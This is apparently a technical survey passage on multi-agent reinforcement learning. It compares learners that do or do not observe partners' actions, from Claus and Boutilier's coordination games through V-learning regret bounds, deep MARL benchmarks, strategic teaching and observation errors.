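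Claus and Boutilier tested pairs of independent learners and pairs of joint-action learners in their two-action coordination game, which pays 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. They recorded how often each pair matched over 50 interactions and averaged the results over 100 trials. Independent learners coordinated quickly, reaching each of the two equilibria in about half of the trials. Joint-action learners did "somewhat better" after the same number of interactions.

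The gap is small because seeing the partner's actions gives a learner nearly the same value estimates, with less noise. Suppose each Q is a plain average of past rewards. Both learners then value action a by averaging the payoffs of the pairs (a, b), and they differ only in how they weight each b. The joint-action learner uses how often the partner chose b in all rounds, while the independent learner in effect uses how often the partner chose b in the rounds when the learner itself played a. If the partner has picked the first action in 14 of 20 rounds, the joint-action learner values its two actions at 7 and 3. An independent learner that has tried each action ten times will also have averages near 7 and 3, give or take about 1.4.

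The joint-action learner has more information, since its table records which pairs of actions yield 10. But it reduces the table to one number per action before choosing, and Boltzmann exploration uses only those numbers. Claus and Boutilier attribute its small lead to a slightly larger difference between the values of its two actions, which makes it choose the better one slightly more often while exploring.

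### When a partner's exploration hides the best pair

Coordination is harder when mistakes are expensive. In the penalty game, k is zero or negative, and both players receive the amount shown.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays A | 10 | 0 | k |
| Learner plays B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Learner plays C | k | 0 | 10 |

The pairs (A, A) and (C, C) are the best equilibria, and (B, B) is a poor but safe one. Early on, the partner explores by choosing each action about a third of the time. Actions A and C then earn (10 + k)/3 on average and B earns 2/3, so B looks best whenever k is below −8. With k = −100, A and C appear to be worth −30. Both kinds of learner make this mistake, because the joint-action learner averages over the same random partner. Once both players favour B, it becomes the best response, and they tend to keep choosing it. Claus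 and Boutilier found that the chance of reaching one of the best equilibria depended on the size of the penalty k.

The climbing game has a single best pair, (A, A), next to two cells with heavy penalties.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C | Average against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Learner plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
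| Learner plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

In this game, the best action looks like the worst one. Claus and Boutilier tracked a pair of learners for 2,500 interactions. The pair began at (C, C), which isn't an equilibrium. The row player then discovered that B earns 6 against C, and the column player eventually switched to B too. Both earned 7 there, and they stayed. To leave for (A, A), a player would need a partner who already played A often. If the partner mixes only A and B, A becomes the better reply only when the partner plays it more than 47% of the time.

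Observing actions can even slow the climb, because joint-action learners, like fictitious players, adapt slowly after a long record of past play. When the row player switches from C to B, the column player should follow. But with accurate payoff estimates, it values C at 5 + p and B at 7p, where p is the share of past rounds in which the row player chose B, so it switches only when p exceeds 5/6. After 100 rounds of C, that takes more than 500 rounds of B. Claus and Boutilier noted this weakness, and their early experiments with beliefs based only on recent rounds were promising.

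They also argued that both kinds of learner play an equilibrium with probability approaching one if they keep trying every action but explore less and less. This guarantee doesn't cover which equilibrium they reach, and each later step of the climb takes longer as exploration falls.

### Optimism with a table of joint payoffs

A joint-action learner stuck at (B, B) in the penalty game has enough information to work out that the team could do better. Claus and Boutilier proposed three ways to use that information when exploring. Each starts from an action's best case, the highest Q(a, b) over all the partner's actions.

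- Optimistic exploration scores each action by its best case.
- Weighted optimistic exploration multiplies the best case by the estimated probability that the partner plays the matching action.
- Combined exploration averages the best case with the ordinary expected value. The experiment gave them equal weight.

If k = −10 and a partner has played A in half of the rounds and B and C in a quarter each, the scores are as follows.

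| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected value | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Optimistic | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Weighted optimistic | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Combined | 6.25 | 1.25 | 3.75 |

The optimistic score rules out B but can't separate A from C, so two players who use it keep incurring the penalty. The other two scores also consider the partner's past actions, which favours A here. With this penalty, ordinary exploration sometimes led to 10 and sometimes to 2, and purely optimistic exploration did badly. Weighted and combined exploration both reached an optimal equilibrium every time, and combined exploration earned more along the way. These were preliminary runs of about 60 interactions in one small game, but they show that the joint table becomes useful once the rule for choosing actions uses it directly.

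### Optimism without seeing the partner

Claus and Boutilier thought that little could be done for independent learners. Two years later, Lauer and Riedmiller found a remedy, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat review in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (2012). In a one-shot game that players repeat, the learner simply remembers the best reward each action has ever brought:

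Q(a) ← the larger of Q(a) and r.

The learner does not change its estimate after a low reward, because it assumes that its partner was exploring and will do better later. In the climbing game, the row player's estimates for its actions rise to 11, 7 and 5, the highest payoff possible for each. A joint-action learner would read the same values from its table, but this learner finds them without observing its partner's actions.

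The penalty game still has two best pairs. Lauer and Riedmiller's learners therefore change their preferred action only when another one becomes strictly better. If (A, A) is the first pair to give a reward of 10, both players receive it in the same round and switch to A. If they later try (C, C), the estimate for C only ties with the estimate for A, so neither switches. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that their method finds optimal play in every cooperative game without randomness, including games in which actions change the situation the players face next.

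Optimistic learning fails when rewards are random. In one variant of the climbing game, (B, B) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of always paying 7. The average is unchanged, but an optimistic learner soon records 14 for B, which is higher than the 11 for A. It never lowers that value, because its rule attributes every reward of 0 to the partner's action.

Two milder forms of optimism are meant to address this problem. One is hysteretic learning, in which a player raises its estimate quickly when a reward is higher than expected and lowers it slowly when the reward is lower. If the row player in the ordinary climbing game uses learning rates of 0.1 upwards and 0.01 downwards against a partner who plays at random, its estimates settle around 6.7 for A, 4.8 for B and 4.2 for C. The best action, A, therefore ranks first, even though its average payoff is the lowest of the three.

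A lenient learner instead becomes less optimistic with experience. In *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013), the learner raises its estimate of an action after every reward above that estimate, but at first lowers it after only about 1% of the rewards below it. Each time it chooses an action, it becomes more willing to lower that action's estimate. When rewards are random, both players may at first overrate B and play it often. This makes them less lenient about B, so its estimate falls towards the true average. They are still lenient about A, so they switch to A.

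Matignon and colleagues compared several rules over 500 trials each, after tuning each rule's settings. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended at the best joint action. In the last column, every cell of the climbing game pays one of two equally likely amounts whose average equals the original payoff. The frequency-based rule in the last row values an action between its highest and average reward, depending on how often the highest one occurs. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

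| Payoff-only rule | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | One random cell | All cells random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 97 | 16 | – | – |
| Optimistic | 100 | 100 | 7 | – |
| Hysteretic | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Frequency-based | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58 |

The 97% for ordinary Q-learning is surprising, given how bad A and C look to a learner with a random partner. That result depended on a carefully chosen schedule for reducing exploration, and Matignon and colleagues showed that changing a single setting could turn success into failure. Panait and colleagues reported better results for lenient learners in the hardest game. Their runs of 7,500 rounds ended at the best pair 93.5% of the time when all cells were random, 99.9% when one cell was random, and 99.2% in the ordinary climbing game. Matignon and colleagues left lenient learners out of their tests because the settings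 were too difficult to tune.

Seeing the partner's actions ought to help most when rewards are random, because an observing learner can average the rewards of each pair of actions separately. If two such learners play at random for 900 rounds of the hardest game, each pair comes up about 100 times. The average for (B, B) is then accurate to about 0.7, easily enough to tell 7 from 11. Both players have the same record, so they can identify (A, A) as the best pair and switch to it together. However, they average about −3.4 per round while exploring, or −3,100 in total, before they start earning 11. The table they have to fill also grows quickly with the number of players.

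Payoff-only learners can sometimes overcome this problem too, if they coordinate their timing. In 2004 Lauer and Riedmiller had each learner keep numbered lists of estimates instead of one estimate per action. If all learners use the same number in the same round, that number always stands for the same joint action, and each learner can average its rewards without knowing what the others did. But the lists need as many entries as there are joint actions, so this learner loses the main practical advantage of ignoring its partners.

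### What a critic sees during training

Deep reinforcement learning replaces these tables with neural networks, so agents can respond to complicated situations, such as the arrangement of robots and shelves in a warehouse. In many methods, one network, the policy, chooses an agent's actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. Agents need the critic only during training, so developers can give it information about the whole team while each policy still acts on what its own agent sees.

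Such methods, often called "centralised", differ in the information they add. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much a policy changes in each update, has an independent version and a multi-agent version, MAPPO. Sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives MAPPO's critic only the overall state, while the critic of another method, MADDPG, receives every agent's observations and actions.

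| Method | Uses others' actions in training | Uses others' observations or the full state in training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning, independent PPO | no | no |
| MAPPO | no | yes |
| MADDPG | yes | yes |
| QMIX, which combines the agents' Q-values into one for the team | yes | yes |

Comparing independent PPO with MAPPO measures the value of seeing more of the state, not the value of seeing partners' actions, although the state may partly reflect those actions.

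Agents can also share parameters, which is a separate choice. They then use one network that takes the agent's identity as an extra input and learns from every agent's experience. An "independent" agent trained this way learns from more than its own payoffs, even if its critic sees only one agent's observations at a time. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020) trained nine methods with and without sharing. Sharing raised average returns everywhere except in the matrix games, and the gains seemed largest where rewards were rare.

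The same benchmark included the penalty and climbing games, in episodes of 25 rounds. In the penalty game with k at −25 or lower, all nine methods, including MADDPG and others that use the partners' actions in training, ended with about 50 points per episode (2 per round) out of a possible 250. In the climbing game, most averaged 175 (7 per round) out of a possible 275. These much larger learners were ending up at the same safe pairs of actions as Claus and Boutilier's learners two decades earlier. A critic that has learned the value of every joint action doesn't help much if the policy still learns to respond to what its partners currently do.

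### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) compares independent PPO and MAPPO in two established environments. In the foraging tasks, agents must combine their strength to collect food, and the maximum score is 1. In the warehouse tasks, the score is the number of deliveries per episode. Each entry is an average over five training runs, with a 95% confidence interval.

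| Task | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 2 agents, full view | 0.908 ± 0.231 | 0.984 ± 0.013 |
| Foraging, 2 agents, partial view | 0.981 ± 0.012 | 0.981 ± 0.018 |
| Foraging, 3 agents, full view | 0.992 ± 0.009 | 0.984 ± 0.013 |
| Foraging, 3 agents, partial view | 0.785 ± 0.068 | 0.872 ± 0.047 |
| Tiny warehouse, 2 agents | 2.72 ± 1.71 | 3.40 ± 5.12 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 agents | 18.53 ± 12.70 | 4.70 ± 6.22 |
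| Small warehouse, 4 agents | 2.71 ± 1.89 | 0.12 ± 0.31 |

In foraging, the wider view seems to help when three agents each see only part of the grid. Agents in the four-agent warehouses also have a partial view, but the independent learners did better there, though the intervals are wide. Papoudakis and colleagues found the opposite in 2020. In their tiny warehouse with four agents, MAPPO scored 49.42 and independent PPO 31.82, also after 40 million steps of training. They tuned each method for the warehouse, while Cardei and colleagues used standard settings for both. The tuning may well have mattered more than the critic's input.

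Cardei and colleagues also built a task-allocation game in which every agent sees the whole state. When several agents choose the same task, the closest one gets it and the others lose a turn. In seven of the game's nine versions, independent PPO and MAPPO have the same average return to two decimal places, probably because MAPPO's central critic has no information that the individual agents lack.

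Other recent comparisons also disagree. In *TABX*, Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) tested both methods in eight simulated battles where each unit sees only a fan-shaped area in front of it. Independent PPO won more often than MAPPO in three. They suggest that the benefit of a central critic depends on what the agents can see and what information the state adds, and they cite earlier evidence that such critics can produce misleading estimates. By contrast, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) reports a cooperative task in which MAPPO reached an average reward of 1.92 after 5,000 episodes and independent PPO reached −23.19. *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) uses a board game that mixes cooperation with competition. MAPPO learned faster there than independent learners and continued to earn higher rewards.

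Most of these scores are returns after a fixed amount of training, so they measure speed only indirectly. Rankings also depend on the benchmark. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found that methods that excel in StarCraft and simulated football can fall behind standard ones in fully cooperative tasks. All eleven methods they tested use central information in training, so the results can't show how independent learners would have done.

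For Q-learning, using the team's joint actions in training doesn't reliably help either. QMIX did better than independent Q-learning in several of the battles that Lee and colleagues tested, but worse in all four foraging tasks that Cardei and colleagues tested. With two agents and a full view, for example, QMIX scored 0.442 and independent Q-learning scored 0.994. QMIX requires the team's value to rise with each agent's own value, so the two methods differ in more than the information they use in training.

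The modern method most similar to Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learner in these tests is a single Q-network that estimates the value of every joint action and chooses for the whole team, so no agent has to guess what its partners will do. Cardei and colleagues could run it in only three versions of the task-allocation game, all with three agents. With five agents, the network would have needed too many outputs, one for each joint action. In the three versions, independent Q-learners earned only 1.5% to 2.2% less than this network, although they clashed over tasks 1.7 to 3.6 times as often.

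## Many players and changing states

A player who keeps a separate payoff estimate for every joint action has more to learn each time another player joins. If ten players have five actions each, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 joint actions, and trying each once takes almost ten million rounds. A player who sees only their own payoffs still has only five actions to learn about.

Keeping five averages wouldn't be enough, because the other players keep changing their actions. Exp3 still works when they do, and its regret bound depends only on the player's own number of actions. If all ten players use it and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, each player's expected regret is at most 0.1 per round after about 1,600 rounds. The record of their joint play is then close to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

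Players who see everyone's actions can also run Exp3, so they face the delay only if they sort payoffs by joint action, which is the obvious way to use what they see.

Reaching a Nash equilibrium, however, can require trying a number of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of players, even when each player has only two actions. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) cites this worst-case lower bound, which holds even for a learner who may pick any joint action and see its exact payoffs.

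### Games whose state changes

In a Markov game, the players' actions determine their rewards and influence the situation, or state, that they face next. Suppose two firms set prices every month, and the state records how many loyal customers each has. A low price reduces this month's profit but may bring in customers for later months.

Play usually consists of K episodes of H steps each. At every step, the players see the state, choose their actions simultaneously and receive rewards between 0 and 1. The current state and the joint action then determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy specifies a mixed strategy for every state and step, and a Nash equilibrium now consists of one policy per player.

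A learner can't judge an action by its immediate reward alone, because the action also affects later rewards. So for each state s, it estimates a value V(s), the total reward it can expect from s to the end of the episode.

### Nash Q-learning and V-learning

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) analyses two rules for two-player zero-sum Markov games. One is a version of Nash Q-learning, which keeps a value Q(s, a, b) for every state, step and pair of actions.

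1. It looks up the entry for the state and the two actions that the players took.
2. It updates this entry: Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a, b) + α·(reward + V(next state) + bonus).
3. It solves the small matrix game formed by the entries for that state, which gives the players' strategies for the next visit.

The rule in fact keeps two tables. It adds the bonus in one, so that the values are probably too high, and subtracts it in the other. In step 3 it finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of the two tables and draws both players' actions from it jointly. So during training the players must share a source of randomness as well as see each other's actions.

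A player using V-learning, the other rule, stores only one value, one visit count and its own mixed strategy for each state and step.

1. It draws an action from its strategy, then sees its reward and the next state.
2. It updates the state's value: V(s) ← (1 − α)·V(s) + α·(reward + V(next state) + bonus).
3. It passes the sum of the reward and V(next state) to a rule like Exp3, which adjusts the strategy for this state and step. Every state and step has its own copy of this rule.

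Both methods set α to (H + 1)/(H + t) on visit t. With ten steps per episode, α is 0.1 on the hundredth visit. If the state's value was 5 and the player earns 1 and moves to a state worth 5, V-learning raises the value to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 6 = 5.1, plus a little for the bonus. A plain average would use α = 0.01, which would give too much weight to early visits, when the estimates of later states' values were still poor. With five actions per player, Nash Q-learning divides the same hundred visits among 25 action pairs, an average of four each.

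V-learning can ignore the rival's actions because a rule like Exp3 works regardless of why an action's payoff has changed. The rival may have acted differently, the game may have moved to a different state, or the value of that state may have been revised. The rule receives all of this as a single number, the reward plus V(next state), and its regret guarantee holds for any sequence of such numbers. The proof for V-learning applies the link between low regret and equilibrium in zero-sum matrix games to each state, working back from the last step.

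| | Nash Q-learning | V-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Values stored for each state and step | two for every action pair | one |
| Uses the rival's actions | yes | no |
| Episodes to find an ε-equilibrium | H⁵·S·A·B/ε² | H⁵·S·max(A, B)/ε² |

Here S is the number of states, A and B are the players' numbers of actions, and the bounds leave out constants and logarithms. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave the bound for V-learning in *V-Learning*, removing a factor of H from the earlier bound. Every rule needs at least order H³·S·(A + B)/ε² episodes, even if it uses the rival's actions, so a rule that uses them could improve on V-learning's bound for this task by at most a factor of order H².

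These bounds concern policies that players can assemble after training, so they don't contradict the large advantage that observing players have in actual play in matrix games. To play V-learning's final policy, a player picks a past episode at random. At each step, it picks a visit to the current state from before that episode, favouring recent visits, and plays the strategy it used then. The episode of that visit becomes the cutoff for the next step. The player must therefore store every strategy it has used. Nash Q-learning's final policy works similarly, but the player looks up past visits by action pair, so it needs to see the rival's actions even after training.

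With more than two players, each player can run V-learning independently. Jin and colleagues proved that the players find an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium within order H⁵·S·A/ε² episodes, where A is now the largest number of actions any player has. This bound grows only logarithmically with the number of players. With ten players, five actions each, ten steps, a hundred states and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible total reward), it gives 50 million episodes. The best earlier bound, for a central method that learns the effect of every joint action, gives about 10^15. V-learning's bound for a correlated equilibrium is A times larger than its bound for a coarse correlated equilibrium.

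The players can train without communicating, but to play the result they must share a random seed at the start so that they all replay the same past visits. If they drew their visits independently, they would lose the correlation and the result might not be an equilibrium. These equilibria are also looser kinds than Nash equilibria. The exponential lower bound for Nash equilibria already applies to games with one state and one step, so no method can avoid it in general.

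### A lock with a hidden combination

V-learning's guarantees assume that every player uses it. Against an arbitrary opponent, a learner who doesn't see the opponent's actions can do very badly. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a game modelled on a combination lock.

At each step, the game is in one of two states. The lock has a fixed secret code with one bit per step, but the opponent draws a new random path through the states in every episode. While the learner is on the path, the code and the current state determine which one of its two actions keeps it there. After one mistake, it can't return to the path in that episode. It earns the high reward only if it is still on the path at the end.

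Since the path is random, the states look like coin tosses to the learner whether or not it is on the path. The learner can infer from the final reward only whether it got every bit right. With 20 steps there are about a million possible codes, and the learner can do little better than try them one by one. The best fixed policy enters the correct code every time. External regret is therefore at least of order min(√(2^H·K), K), so it grows in proportion to the number of episodes K until K reaches about 2^H.

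A learner who saw the opponent's actions, and had learned what those actions do, could open this lock one bit at a time. The opponent controls where each of the learner's two actions leads. They must lead to different states on the path and to the same state off it. The learner could therefore tell from the opponent's action whether it had already made a mistake.

### What visible actions and policies add

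Seeing an opponent's actions does not always help. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) constructed games in which the opponent's action only determines what the learner sees next, so observing the action adds no information. The opponent draws one of H policies at random in each episode, and the learner can't tell which. The learner's regret against the best fixed policy is at least of order min(K, 2^H)/H, even though it sees every action.

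Learners do much better if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode. They can then estimate what any policy of their own would have earned against it, which amounts to full feedback about policies. Liu, Wang and Jin use a rule like Hedge and treat each policy as one action. There are A^(SH) deterministic policies, but Hedge's regret depends on that number only through its logarithm. Their regret is of order √(H⁴·S²·A·K), ignoring logarithmic factors, where A counts the pairs of actions.

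This rule is impractical because, even with only two actions, ten states and ten steps, it would have to track 2^100 policies. A faster rule is unlikely to exist, because the same paper proves that achieving low regret is computationally hard, even if the learner knows the game and the opponent chooses from a small, known set of policies.

Revealed policies stop helping if the benchmark may also use memory. Suppose the opponent fixes all H of its actions in each episode by tossing coins beforehand, and the learner earns 1 for matching the last action and nothing otherwise. Any learner succeeds half the time. But a policy with memory, chosen in hindsight, could recognise each episode by the opponent's first H − 1 actions and always match the last one, at least until these openings begin to repeat. The learner's regret is therefore of order K for exponentially many episodes. Counting this as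 a failure to learn seems harsh, since nobody could have predicted the coin tosses.

### Competing with the value of the game

Nash regret is a more reasonable target here. Tian and colleagues gave a version of V-learning whose Nash regret is of order H²·(SA)^(1/3)·K^(2/3) for large K. The learner doesn't see its opponents' actions, and the bound doesn't depend on how many opponents there are or how many actions they have. They also analysed a version of Nash Q-learning for a learner who does see the actions. Its regret is of order √(H⁵·S·A·B·K), where B is the number of joint actions of all the opponents.

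The next table shows how many episodes each learner needs before its bound becomes informative by falling below H, the largest possible loss per episode. The figures are for ten steps, ten states at each step and five actions per player, and omit constants and logarithms.

| Learner | One opponent | Nine opponents |
|---|---|---|
| V-learning, actions hidden | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Q-learning, actions seen | 250,000 | 98 billion |

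The observing learner's bound grows more slowly with the number of episodes K and eventually becomes smaller than V-learning's. This takes about 6 million episodes with one opponent and about 4 × 10^23 with nine. With nine opponents, the learner should therefore in practice ignore the actions it sees and use V-learning.

Tian and colleagues' bound has an exponent of 2/3 even when the opponent never changes its policy. Such an opponent is part of a fixed environment, where regret of order √K is possible against the stronger benchmark of the best policy. In *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (February 2026), Liu, Luo and colleagues addressed this with a benchmark that depends on how varied the opponent's play is. This benchmark, the empirical Nash value, is the value of a game in which the opponent may use in each state only the strategies it used there during the K episodes.

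For example, suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors, which has one state and one step, plays rock in the first half of the rounds and paper in the second half. The benchmark for Nash regret is the ordinary value of the game, which is 0. The new benchmark is 1/3 per round, which the learner can guarantee against an opponent restricted to rock and paper by playing paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. The benchmark for external regret is 1/2 per round, which the learner would earn by always playing paper, the best fixed action in hindsight. The new benchmark therefore lies between the other two, and it equals the benchmark for external regret if the opponent never changes.

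Measured this way, the learner's regret is at most of order

min{√K + (CK)^(1/3), √(LK)},

where C measures the variance of the opponent's policies, L is the number of times the opponent switches, and the factors for states, steps and actions are left out. Over a million episodes, this is about 1,000 for a fixed opponent, 3,200 for one who switches ten times and 10,000 in the worst case. The rule is a form of V-learning that restarts its Exp3-like rules at intervals. Frequent restarts help it follow a changing opponent but make it relearn the same things if the opponent stays put. The learner doesn't know C or L in advance, so a second layer of the rule watches for signs of change and adjusts the restarts.

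That left open whether regret of order √K is possible in the worst case. In November 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues proved that it is, in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*. They also explained why V-learning only achieves K^(2/3). Suppose the learner's loss at a second-step state is 0 in each of the first 990,000 episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000. The running average of this loss rises only to 0.01. Over the last 10,000 episodes, the averages passed back to the first step add up to about 50, while the true losses add up to 10,000. Giving recent visits more weight shortens the delay but makes the averages noisier. Even with the best compromise between the two, V-learning with a fixed restart schedule has regret of order K^(2/3) in some games.

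The new rule considers a huge collection of tables, each with a guess at the value of every state, instead of keeping one running estimate per state. It learns a separate set of strategies for each table and gives more weight to tables whose guesses are consistent from one step to the next and agree with the rewards it receives. Its regret is of order H^(3/2)·S·√(AK), where S is the total number of states across all steps. But the number of tables can be as large as (HK + 1)^S, or about 10^700 for a hundred states, ten steps and a million episodes. Nobody has yet found an efficient rule with the same rate.

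The lower bound of Liu, Wang and Jin shows that learners who see the opponent's actions can't achieve low external regret in general, although the introduction to the November paper describes this as well established. Tian and colleagues proved a √K guarantee for such learners, but for Nash regret. By that measure, a learner facing one opponent does benefit from seeing its actions, because a rule the learner can run in practice then has regret of order √K.

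### Policy gradient and Q-learning without observation

V-learning was designed so that its guarantees could be proved. In practice, people often give each player an ordinary single-agent method, such as policy gradient, in which the player shifts its strategy slightly in the direction it estimates, from its own episodes, would earn more. Single-agent guarantees don't carry over, because each player's environment changes as the others learn. Convergence results exist for some classes of games, but they all rely on making the players' learning more orderly in some way.

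Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich proved in 2020 that independent policy gradient finds an approximate equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum Markov game in a number of episodes polynomial in 1/ε, if one player learns much more slowly than the other. The fast player faces a nearly fixed opponent and has time to find a good response, while the slow player in effect improves its policy against good responses. The players have to agree in advance which of them will be slow. As Jin and colleagues point out, the result also assumes that play reaches the important states often enough without deliberate exploration. Zhang's 2026 result for Markov games relies on a similar assumption.

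In Sayin and colleagues' decentralised Q-learning, each player instead learns at two speeds, updating the estimates for its own actions quickly and the values of states slowly. Each state is therefore nearly a fixed matrix game while the players learn to play it. The players converge to equilibrium without having different roles or seeing each other's actions, but the theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence.

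Markov potential games, in which the potential function depends on the players' policies instead of their actions, allow more than two players. According to Song and colleagues, the earlier guarantee for independent policy gradient requires a number of episodes of order 1/ε⁶. They reduced this to

Φ·H³·S·(A₁ + … + A_m)/ε³,

where Φ is the largest possible value of the potential and A_i is the number of player i's actions. A tenfold reduction in ε thus multiplies the number of episodes by a thousand instead of a million. For ten players with five actions each, the sum in the formula is 50, compared with the 9,765,625 joint actions.

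In the faster method, each player in turn learns a best response while the others keep their policies fixed, and then the player with the most to gain switches to its best response. Every switch raises the potential by about ε or more, so there can be at most about Φ/ε switches. The method reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, which V-learning isn't guaranteed to reach with many players, and no player needs to see another's actions. But the players have to follow a schedule and compare how much each would gain.

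In a team, a Nash equilibrium may be far worse than the best joint policy. Yongacoglu and colleagues gave the first proof that independent learners can reach the best joint policy in teams whose state changes at random. Each agent sees the state and its own costs. It keeps its policy nearly fixed through long phases and uses Q-learning to evaluate that policy. It then compares the result with the lowest cost in its recent phases. If the two are close, it tends to keep its policy, and otherwise it searches more widely.

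Agents need long phases because they can't judge a policy from one reward when its consequences arrive later and the other agents are also experimenting. The theorem guarantees convergence but includes no estimate of how long it takes. An older method, Optimal Adaptive Play, already guaranteed convergence for agents who see each other's actions, though they have to learn about every joint action in every state.

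## When observation helps, when it can be ignored and when it does harm

According to a simple argument, seeing the other players' actions can never hurt a learner:

1. A learner who sees the others' actions is free to ignore them.
2. Ignoring them costs nothing.
3. A learner who sees more can therefore do at least as well as one who sees less.

If a single learner's opponents don't react to it, its best rule with observation is at least as good as its best payoff-only rule, because it can ignore what it observes. For example, if a rival draws its actions from a fixed probability distribution, an observing learner can run Exp3 or any other payoff-only rule and expect the same payoffs as a learner who sees only its own payoffs.

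But a learner has to choose a rule before it knows which is best, and it can ignore misleading observations only if it recognises them. The second premise can also fail, because opponents may behave differently once they expect the learner to respond to what they do.

### Opponents who expect a response

*Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) gives an example in which a player loses by learning. The row player's payoff comes first.

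| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Row plays down | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

The row player earns more from up than from down whatever the column player does, and the column player's best response to up is right. In the only equilibrium, (up, right), both earn 13. But the row player can use what economists call strategic teaching, playing down in every round so that the column player learns that left is better and switches to it. The row player then earns 15 and the column player only 7.

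If the row player knew that the column player would always play right, it would have no reason to play down, and both would earn 13. The column player earns 6 less per round because it can learn. Once the row player has started playing down, ignoring it would reduce the column player's payoff from 7 to 6, because the column player would keep playing right. Ignoring the row player helps only if the row player knows in advance that the column player will do so.

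Giving both players more information doesn't solve the problem. If the row player can also see whether the column player has switched, it can teach the column player more reliably, and successful teaching reduces the players' total payoff from 26 to 22. In a zero-sum game, two players can't both earn more from new information, although both may approach equilibrium sooner.

More careful learning doesn't protect the column player either. If the row player's payoffs from down were 17 and 14 instead of 15 and 9, (down, left) would be the only equilibrium. A column player using an uncoupled rule that reaches equilibrium in every game would have to learn to play left in this changed game. The column player's own payoffs are the same in both games, so they would also learn to play left in the original game if the row player behaved the same way. Schipper concludes that no uncoupled rule can both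 reach equilibrium in all two-by-two games and be one that each player wants to keep when the other uses it. The problem disappears in games where one outcome is best for everyone, since nobody gains by teaching the others to do anything else.

The row player can earn slightly more, about 15.5, by playing down just over half the time, with left still the column player's best response. This is the row player's Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a mixed strategy and letting the other player best-respond.

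Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Is Knowledge Power?*, studied pairs of learning rules in which each rule is a best reply to the other. If one player knows the game and the other has only partial information about it, there is always such a pair that gives the informed player its Stackelberg value. In some settings, no such pair gives the other player its own Stackelberg value on average. This happens because either the informed player's actions reveal too little, or the informed player would switch to a rule that reveals less if the other player acted on what it learned. When neither player fully knows the game, the player that starts with less information sometimes does better, because it can learn the rest faster.

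An opponent can also choose its actions to mislead a learner about the opponent's payoffs. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) constructs an example in which the learner has correct advice about how to get its Stackelberg value. The opponent punishes the learner whenever it tries a strategy that should achieve that value, and otherwise follows an ordinary low-regret rule. The opponent keeps its own regret low while acting as if it had different payoffs, and the learner abandons the correct strategy.

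### Misread actions

Observations can do harm even if nobody intends it. Suppose each robot in a group earns 10 if they all help lift a crate. If any robot doesn't help, those that do earn 0. A robot that works alone earns 6. All the robots use fictitious play and know these payoffs, but each misreads every other robot's action 10% of the time.

When every robot helps, each earns 10. But even if they all help every time, each robot's record shows every other one helping only 90% of the time. With five robots, each estimates the chance that all the others will help at 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so helping seems worth 6.6. With six robots, the estimate falls to 0.59 and helping seems worth only 5.9, so all six stop helping.

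Chapman, Williamson and Jennings (2012), in *Filtered Fictitious Play for Perturbed Observation Potential Games and Decentralised POMDPs*, proved that observation errors can prevent fictitious play from settling at some or all of the strict pure equilibria of a potential game, sometimes including the best one. With N players and an error rate of ε, play can settle at an equilibrium only if each player's equilibrium action is still a best response when that player believes the others will all play theirs with probability (1 − ε)^(N−1).

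A robot that sees only its own payoffs would find that helping earns 10 and keep helping. Misreadings would affect it only when teammates changed their actions because of faulty observations. But Chapman and colleagues point out that learners who treat their teammates as part of a noisy environment learn very slowly in practice.

Players who know the error rate can correct for it. If a rival has two actions and the player misreads either with probability ε, then

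true frequency = (observed frequency − ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε).

If 10% of observations are wrong, an action observed 66% of the time was actually played 70% of the time. Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar (2010), in *Security Games with Decision and Observation Errors*, showed that smoothed fictitious play can still converge to the original equilibrium in games with two actions per player if both players correct for these errors. The correction also magnifies random error in the observed frequency. When 40% of observations are wrong, it multiplies that random error by five, so a player needs 25 times as many rounds for the same accuracy.

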